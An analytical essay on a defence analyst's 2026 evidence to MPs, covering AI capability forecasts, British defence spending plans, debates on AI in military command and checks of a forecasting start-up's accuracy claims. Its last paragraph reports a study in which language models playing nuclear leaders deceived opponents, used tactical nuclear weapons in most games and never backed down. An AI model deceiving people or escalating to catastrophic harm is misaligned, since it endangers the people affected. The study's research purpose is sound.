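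One of Dear's supporting claims is doubtful. He said that a presidential memorandum on AI under Joe Biden had a clause for nationalising any company that reached AGI. Later in the session, Stringer repeated this as American policy while suggesting what a British bill on readiness for war should contain. The document is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI rules, classes it in the entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. JD Supra's legal summary, *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*, describes it as guidance on the federal government's use of AI. A power to take over a company would be unusual in such a document, and Dear did not quote the clause.

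### From an hour to a working year

Dear's most specific forecast was that, if the current trend continued, AI models would by 2029 be able to complete tasks that take a person a full working year. He told the committee that they could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds in 2023 and an hour in 2025. He said the time it took for this task length to double had fallen from seven months to four.

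A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings from one hour. The date therefore depends heavily on which doubling time holds, and somewhat on when in 2025 the count begins.

| Doubling time | Time for 11 doublings | Year-long tasks, counting from January 2025 | Year-long tasks, counting from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 44 months | September 2028 | August 2029 |
| 7 months | 77 months | June 2031 | May 2032 |

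So 2029 is right only if the faster pace lasts nearly four years. Dear's starting point of 30 seconds also makes the trend look faster than it was. His figures resemble those of METR, a research group that tests AI models, but METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at around five minutes. Going from five minutes to an hour in two years means doubling roughly every seven months. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That progress is at least as fast as the slower pace, but it does not show whether the faster pace has held.

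Even the slower pace would matter a great deal. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, and China is six to 12 months behind, its models can handle tasks only between a third and an eighth as long. The gap in task length would keep growing even if China stayed the same number of months behind.

The 50 per cent figure that Dear mentioned in passing refers to METR's measure, which treats a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds at it half the time. That standard is useful in software, where a programmer can run the code and throw away the failures, but much less useful at sea or in the air. Dear nevertheless concluded that anyone who expects to need crewed or partly crewed systems in 2030 is making a large bet against AI progress. He said he was not relying mainly on coding and mentioned gains in mathematics, robotics and self-driving vehicles.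 But task length is a poor measure of a model's ability to fly an aircraft, which involves a long series of short decisions, any of which can be fatal. Baselining, which Dear proposed in 2023, would be a better measure because it counts errors.

Dear was more cautious about a specific purchase. When the MP Mike Martin, who had just visited the shipyard at Barrow, asked whether it was mad to spend decades on crewed submarines, Dear did not say that it was. He praised Atlantic Bastion, a Royal Navy scheme under which industry proposes large numbers of cheaper autonomous systems to achieve a stated result. He wanted equivalents in the other services as a hedge against crewed platforms becoming obsolete.

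Strachan had given a reason for such caution when he opened his evidence, saying that old trends continue alongside new ones and that no armed force starts with a clean slate. He thought the attention paid to drones in Ukraine had hidden failures that were just as serious. The country had not thought properly about conscription before the full-scale invasion, and still had no good way of matching people's skills to jobs, so a computer specialist could end up as a frontline infantryman. This does not contradict Dear's forecast, but it limits what follows from it, because better software would not have given Ukraine a working system of conscription.

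### Ready by 2030

Dear thought British policy was making war more likely in the short term. He told the MPs that Russia already had a war economy and that China wanted to be able to seize Taiwan by 2027. Britain was saying it would be ready by about 2030, which gave an enemy that believed this a reason to attack before then.

The argument assumes that rivals take British promises seriously, but in the same session Dear put the chance that Britain would carry out its plans by 2030 at about 30 per cent. A Russian planner who agreed with him would see no closing window and so no reason to hurry. The danger Dear described is greatest if Britain's announcements are believable and its present forces are weak. If nobody believes the announcements, the problem is the weakness itself, and in both cases the remedy is to spend sooner.

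John Healey made a similar complaint about timing when he resigned as Defence Secretary on 12 June 2026. According to Janes, he wrote to the Prime Minister that the extra money was "backloaded", although the pressure to get forces ready came in the first two years. Airforce Technology later judged the spending too slow to deter Russia credibly.

Martin also asked Dear for the probability of a major conventional war. Dear said about 20 per cent, up from around 10 per cent a few years before. He gave no period, which makes the figure hard to interpret. It also means the forecast fails the standard he set in 2019, when he wanted commanders to make predictions that events could prove wrong.

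### Demand, pilots and names

The MP Jesse Norman asked the witnesses to score Britain's seriousness out of ten. Dear gave a three, by which he meant a 30 per cent chance that a reasonable observer in 2030 would accept that Britain had done what was listed in the government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. Stringer also gave a three. He uses the term "say-do gap" for the difference between what British defence announces and what it does, and Dear has adopted the phrase.

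Dear attributed the gap first to investors' doubts that the ministry would buy what defence technology companies made. Ministers and officials tend to think these companies lack capital, but he said there was plenty, at least for young companies. He had failed to persuade investors when he was an executive at Fujitsu and, having since founded a start-up, was hearing the same doubts. He was therefore sceptical of a £300 million government fund for investment in defence companies. He argued that such funds make sense where no customer exists, but that here the ministry should be the customer. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) had made the same point: "Capital follows contracts".

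He also thought the ministry was too easily satisfied with pilot projects, which look good in an officer's appraisal and in a press release but seldom change how the forces fight. He saw weak accountability as well. The government's industrial strategy for defence includes a table of who is responsible for what, which Dear welcomed as a first, but it lists posts rather than named people. He guessed that half of senior civil servants change jobs within two years, well before most programmes finish, so the person who made a promise is rarely still in the post to answer for it.

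Dear's company, Cassi, sells AI forecasting to this market and would gain if the ministry bought more, faster and from newer firms. He openly acknowledged this interest when he recommended that government make far more use of AI forecasting. His interest is a reason to check his account of what investors think, since he is one of the people asking them for money. It is less of a reason to doubt the complaint about unnamed officials, which anyone can confirm by reading the table.

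Some of his comparisons are looser. He compared the two years in which Britain hopes to agree contracts for major programmes with an American target of 30 days for deploying the latest AI models, although the first figure covers ships and aircraft and the second covers software. He also wanted a law setting a minimum share of frontline equipment that must be autonomous, and said an American law had required 50 per cent by 2015. The law he seems to have had in mind, passed in 2000, set a goal of one-third of deep-strike aircraft by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. US forces met neither goal, which suggests that a legal target alone would not close the gap.

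### The Defence Investment Plan

When Dear gave evidence, the government had yet to say how it would pay for the SDR. He said the delay was already doing harm. The ministry had postponed a meeting with the companies that might build the SDR's central project, a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

The government finally published *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) on 30 June, promising £298 billion over four years. In *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office put the increase over earlier plans at £15 billion. The plan allocates £1.8 billion to the targeting web. The Independent reported in 2025 that the web would be in place by 2027, but the plan schedules full operating capability for between 2030 and 2035.

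Dear had also placed great hope in the SDR's promise to fund novel technology. He told the MPs that the SDR would move 10 per cent of the defence budget into such technology every year. The promise was actually 10 per cent of the budget for buying equipment, which is much smaller. An official announcement reposted by UKPOL contained the same error.

| | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
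| Novel technology | £2.1bn | £2.6bn | £3.1bn | £3.2bn |
| Share of equipment procurement | 12% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Share of the whole defence budget (calculated) | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Part of the novel total labelled "Other" | £910m | £890m | £980m | £1.1bn |

The government comfortably meets its own target but falls well short of the one Dear described. Over the four years, it allocates about £11 billion to novel technology and £47 billion to submarines.

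Dear had also warned that, without a definition of "novel", the services would relabel projects they already had. Ten days after his evidence, a defence minister, Luke Pollard, came close to confirming this. He said in a written answer, carried in Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment* (2026), that the 10 per cent would include "a significant number of existing defence programmes" already at the cutting edge. Some of those programmes may be novel, but "Other" is the largest category in the first two years, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is going to anything new.

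Ministers and officials have acted on some of the other complaints. The ministry must now report to Parliament every year on its progress against the plan, starting by July 2027. That is slower than the live public dashboard Dear suggested, but it serves the same purpose. Rupert Pearce, the official in charge of buying equipment, told MPs in July that he aims to cut the wait for contracts on big programmes from four years to two, and that digital purchases under £50 million already took four to six months on average (Public Accounts Committee, *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, 2026).

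The harder problem is demand. The government has left part of its spending for 2030 to 2035 unallocated so that it can respond to new technology. Jeremy Pocklington, the ministry's most senior civil servant, told the committee that nobody could know now which drones to buy in five years' time. Dear's forecast supports him, because if AI improves as fast as Dear expects, a ten-year purchasing plan is worthless. But investors want to see orders, and so does Dear. When asked what companies could now do that an ordinary four-year budget would not have allowed, Pearce named a fighter, a training jet and munitions factories. These long, traditional programmes offer little to a start-up whose product may be obsolete in a year. The ministry could resolve this by committing to spend a fixed sum each year on drones, for example, and choosing the models late. The plan does some of this, with £400 million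 a year for the ministry's innovation agency and contracts worth up to £100 million for British technology firms that have done little or no business with the ministry.

Companies have yet to be convinced by the Defence Investment Plan. Hill (2026), in *Industry relief over UK DIP tempered by lack of detail*, reported worries about how the government would carry it out. In mid-October, Army Technology judged that the plan was still unclear (*The UK Defence Investment Plan remains unclear*, 2026).

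Whether Dear's 30 per cent forecast was too gloomy depends on how much of the SDR has to happen. If every recommendation counts, it was too generous, because the government has already said that it will not expand the cadet forces by 30 per cent until 2035, five years late. If most of them would be enough, the forecast is still open, but it will be hard to judge because the review contains few hard targets. RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* criticised this lack of targets when the review came out.

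## Whether machines can do a commander's job

Dear's argument that machines will take over military judgement relies heavily on sceptics' failed predictions about AI. In February 2026 he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that everybody who had bet against AI progress so far had been wrong. He said sceptics had claimed that computers would not win at chess, that Go needed human intuition, that poker needed human bluffing, and that no machine would out-reason people, which AI then did at the international mathematical olympiads. He expected sceptics to be proved wrong next, and soon, about judgement and the control of vehicles.

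The list is good evidence against claims that machines will never match a particular human faculty, but weaker evidence about when they will. Many people who doubted that a technology would arrive by a particular date have been right, and driverless cars are the usual example. On the podcast The NeuralPod in 2025, Dear said he still yearned for cars that truly drove themselves. His warning against planning for crewed systems in 2030 holds only if he is right about the date as well as the direction of change.

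Every contest on the list also has fixed rules and an undisputed result, whereas in war the two sides dispute the rules, change their aims and sometimes both claim to have won. Kenneth Payne, who gave evidence beside Dear in 2023, illustrates the difference in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* by describing how protesters in San Francisco stranded Waymo's driverless cars by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. Even in Go, where the rules are fixed, an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest programs in 2023, seven years after AlphaGo's victory, by using a weakness that another program had found. An enemy in war would look for similar weaknesses.

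AI's recent work in mathematics strengthens Dear's case more than its olympiad results do. Olympiad examiners already know the solutions to their problems, but by December 2026 AI systems had proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This makes it hard to argue that machines only rearrange what people have already worked out. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so a system can try thousands of bad ideas and waste only computing time. A commander cannot work this way, because trying a bad idea gets people killed. The mathematics is therefore stronger evidence that a machine can devise a plan than that it can judge whether the plan will work.

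Dear asked the MPs what would change their minds, so that developers could try to meet that test. Mike Martin replied that organisations change only when they face extinction, and none of the MPs named a test.

### Inference, orientation and practice

Some critics think no such test would help, because machines reason in the wrong way. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, cite Dear's 2019 article for RUSI several times and call predictions of AI command "dangerously wrong". They argue that machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, whereas command needs abduction, which finds the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. Suppose a neighbouring army moves bridging equipment to the border, as it did before each of its last ten exercises. An analyst using induction expects an eleventh exercise. If the army has also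 sent blood supplies forward, an analyst using abduction may infer an invasion, although none of the ten earlier cases ended in one. Hunter and Bowen say that more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction.

Dear's best answer to Hunter and Bowen is the language model. Payne asked a model whose training data ended in the summer of 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine. It rated an invasion "likely" in nine of ten attempts, and cited Vladimir Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights. That looks like abduction, although Payne already knew the answer, and a model that called every feared invasion likely would have done just as well. The new mathematics is harder for Hunter and Bowen to explain, because finding a proof usually means guessing at an idea and then testing it. Even if engineers train these systems by induction, that may not limit what the systems can do.

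The biggest obstacle Hunter and Bowen identify is undecidability, which means that no algorithm can solve certain problems in every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complicated enough to contain such problems, so war presumably does too. But this rules out only a perfect method, which human generals also lack. Dear's argument requires only that a machine do better than the officer who would otherwise decide. Novelty is a harder problem for his argument, because baselining, his comparison of human and machine error rates, can use only past or simulated cases.

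Military writers often draw on the American theorist John Boyd, who described decision-making as a loop in which people observe, orient, decide and act. Many of his readers concluded that the faster side wins. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, thinks they neglected orientation, the mixture of culture, experience and new information through which people make sense of what they observe. He argues that AI cannot safely complement people in understanding a strategic situation, "let alone replace" them. He adds that war is non-linear, in that small events can have very large effects and the enemy reacts to whatever a commander does.

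Much of this applies to human commanders too. They fail to foresee the large effects of small events, and their culture and experience can mislead them. Johnson's claim that AI cannot even complement human judgement now looks too strong, at least for forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, compared the forecasts of a system built around a language model with prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events. The system was less accurate than the markets, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the markets alone.

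Johnson's point about boundaries is harder for Dear to answer. Armed forces often propose to limit machines to tactical tasks, or to let them predict while people judge. Johnson expects both boundaries to blur. For example, a recommendation to destroy one radar is tactical, but the strike may bring another country into the war. Johnson draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents and found that failures in complex, tightly connected systems spread before anyone can stop them. Because baselining measures tasks one at a time and these accidents come from how tasks interact, a headquarters could fail even if every part of it had passed its test.

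Even a good machine may make commanders worse at their jobs. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, focus on what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. Officers develop it by making their own judgements, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that software takes away that practice. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. They also fear that headquarters using similar models will have the same blind spots, and that designers will build political choices into the software where commanders cannot see them.

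Dear could reply that few people regret losing a skill once a machine does the work better, but that holds only while the machine works and the enemy has not found a way to fool it. The loss of skill would also distort baselining. If officers who depend on software make more mistakes without it, the machine will pass the comparison even if it has not improved. The armed forces would therefore have to keep testing some officers who had trained without the software.

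Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are closer to Dear in their remedies than in their diagnosis. They want records of each commander's reasoning, which Dear asked for in 2019, as well as people assigned to challenge that reasoning and a fallback that works without AI. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), an Alan Turing Institute study based partly on interviews with British defence practitioners, predicts that AI will change command posts and the military's idea of itself in a less orderly way than either side describes.

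### Everything is prediction

Dear founded Cassi in 2025 and named it after Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess whose true prophecies nobody believed. He traces its method to a paper he wrote as a master's student in 2011 about the campaign to kill or capture Taliban leaders. In it he asked what the campaign was meant to achieve and how anyone would know if it had worked.

Dear's premise is that "everything is prediction". A person who reaches for a cup of coffee predicts that it will be cool enough to drink, and waits longer next time if it is too hot. He regards a plan or strategy as the same kind of prediction over a longer period, about what will follow from an action.

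A client of Cassi begins by stating an outcome, with a date and a source that will settle whether it happened. Dear and his future co-founder complained in 2015 that Britain's terrorism threat level implied about a 75 per cent chance of an attack, which could not be true from day to day. The client's staff and Cassi's AI then suggest factors that might affect the outcome, and estimate how likely each one is and how much it would change the odds. In an example on Cassi's website, an invented widget company wants its new product to outperform the old one by more than half. A 20 per cent rise in the research budget has a 73 per cent chance of happening and a "relevance" of 97 per cent, so the managers would know where to concentrate.

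Cassi updates the estimates as news arrives and scores everyone who contributes. It normally shows clients only the ten best forecasters, so that nobody suffers for forecasting badly. Dear told The NeuralPod that this would be valuable even without AI, and he is probably right. It is a practical version of the written reasoning he wanted from commanders in 2019.

He also described a client whose staff thought an event was slightly more likely not to happen than to happen, while the AI was 96 per cent confident that it would. When the staff saw the AI's reasoning, they decided it was right. Dear did not say whether the event happened, so the story shows only that the AI was persuasive, which is what worries Brittain-Hale and Soldaat.

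### The claim of 50 per cent

Cassi advertises that it forecasts "50% more accurately than humans". The claim is based on its website's accuracy figures of 75 per cent for Cassi and 50 per cent for people, which Dear also gave on the podcast. Neither he nor the website identifies the test, the questions or the people. On yes-or-no questions, tossing a coin would be right about half the time, so either these people forecast no better than chance or "accuracy" means something other than the share of correct answers.

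Better evidence comes from ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives a ceasefire an 80 per cent chance of lasting until Christmas and it lasts, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it collapses, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and because the gap is squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The institute now converts the average into a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers "50 per cent" gets 50.

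In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) placed Cassi joint second with a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Superforecasters led both by 0.017 on the Brier score, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress. The following month Dear told MPs that Cassi had the world's leading model in the field, ahead of xAI's Grok, and that such models performed at superforecaster levels, but neither claim was yet true, at least on ForecastBench.

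Six months later both were close to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked Cassi first among AI systems in July. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one between them about 41 per cent of the time. That is an impressive result for a start-up competing with xAI and Google DeepMind, but Cassi was far from being 50 per cent better than the best people.

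The human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each answered once. The institute adjusts statistically for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has as much at stake as Dear, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

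Market prices complicate the result further. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms. For each of these questions, the organisers show forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged.

| Forecaster (questions from prediction platforms, August 2026) | Brier Index |
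|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, from their 2024 forecasts | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating it, but neither lead was conclusive once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. Cassi therefore seems to add something beyond the market price, but it also uses that price. When its forecast differs sharply from the market's, a language model reviews the answer, and Bastani and colleagues found that this step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01.

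A headquarters will seldom have such a market price, because nobody runs a busy market on whether a particular brigade will hold a particular town. The fall from 68.1 to 51.5 shows how badly simple models can do without one. Cassi, which searches the news and combines several models, would probably lose much less. But its ensemble in the January results consisted of o3 and GPT-5, both made by OpenAI, so they may well share some of the blind spots that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear.

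Other research broadly agrees with ForecastBench but puts the machines a little further behind. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from the forecasting site Metaculus, found that AI systems beat the public but trailed the best forecasters. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted that they would catch up in about six months. If the "humans" in Cassi's advertisement are ordinary members of the public, the company is probably right that it beats them, though the margin is unknown.

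None of these tests compared machines with serving commanders, and the nearest comparison is with business managers. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest where language models and 346 managers predicted which of 30 live crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The best human predictions were right for three of every five pairs of projects, and the leading models were significantly more accurate.

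### From a forecast to an order

A commander's decision changes the outcome, whereas the managers in that contest were judging projects that would go ahead whatever they said. Suppose an analysis gives a garrison a 60 per cent chance of holding a town if a supply convoy arrives and a 30 per cent chance if it does not. Sending the convoy appears to raise the garrison's chances by 30 percentage points, but convoys get through most easily where the enemy is weak, and there the garrison would probably have held anyway. Both forecasts can therefore be accurate while the advice drawn from them is wrong. No one can fully check the advice afterwards, because the commander either sends the convoy or does not, and only one of the two forecasts can be compared with a result. ForecastBench tests the ability to foresee events, which Cassi has, but not the ability to judge how a decision would change them.

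Choosing a goal takes more than forecasting. One plan might have a 70 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and another a 55 per cent chance of success and almost no nuclear risk. Even if those forecasts were perfect, the choice would depend on how much the objective is worth and who has the right to risk so many lives for it. Cassi's demand for a measurable outcome makes a commander's aim clearer, but it can also lead commanders to replace the aim with something easier to count, as American commanders did with enemy dead in Vietnam.

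Dear leaves goals to people, "for a while, at least". He also accepts that a leader may overrule Cassi, provided the system records whether the leader turned out to be right. Used this way, Cassi is decision support, and most of the critics' objections are weaker. But Dear said on The NeuralPod that Cassi would eventually tell clients when to let machines decide alone. An organisation would need evidence about how machines choose, as well as how they forecast, before doing that.

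In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them, which is much of what Johnson and other sceptics thought they could not do. Yet at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever gave way, even when losing. People also take risks in war games that they would avoid in a real crisis, so by Dear's standard officers should play the same games before anyone decides how much worse the machines are.
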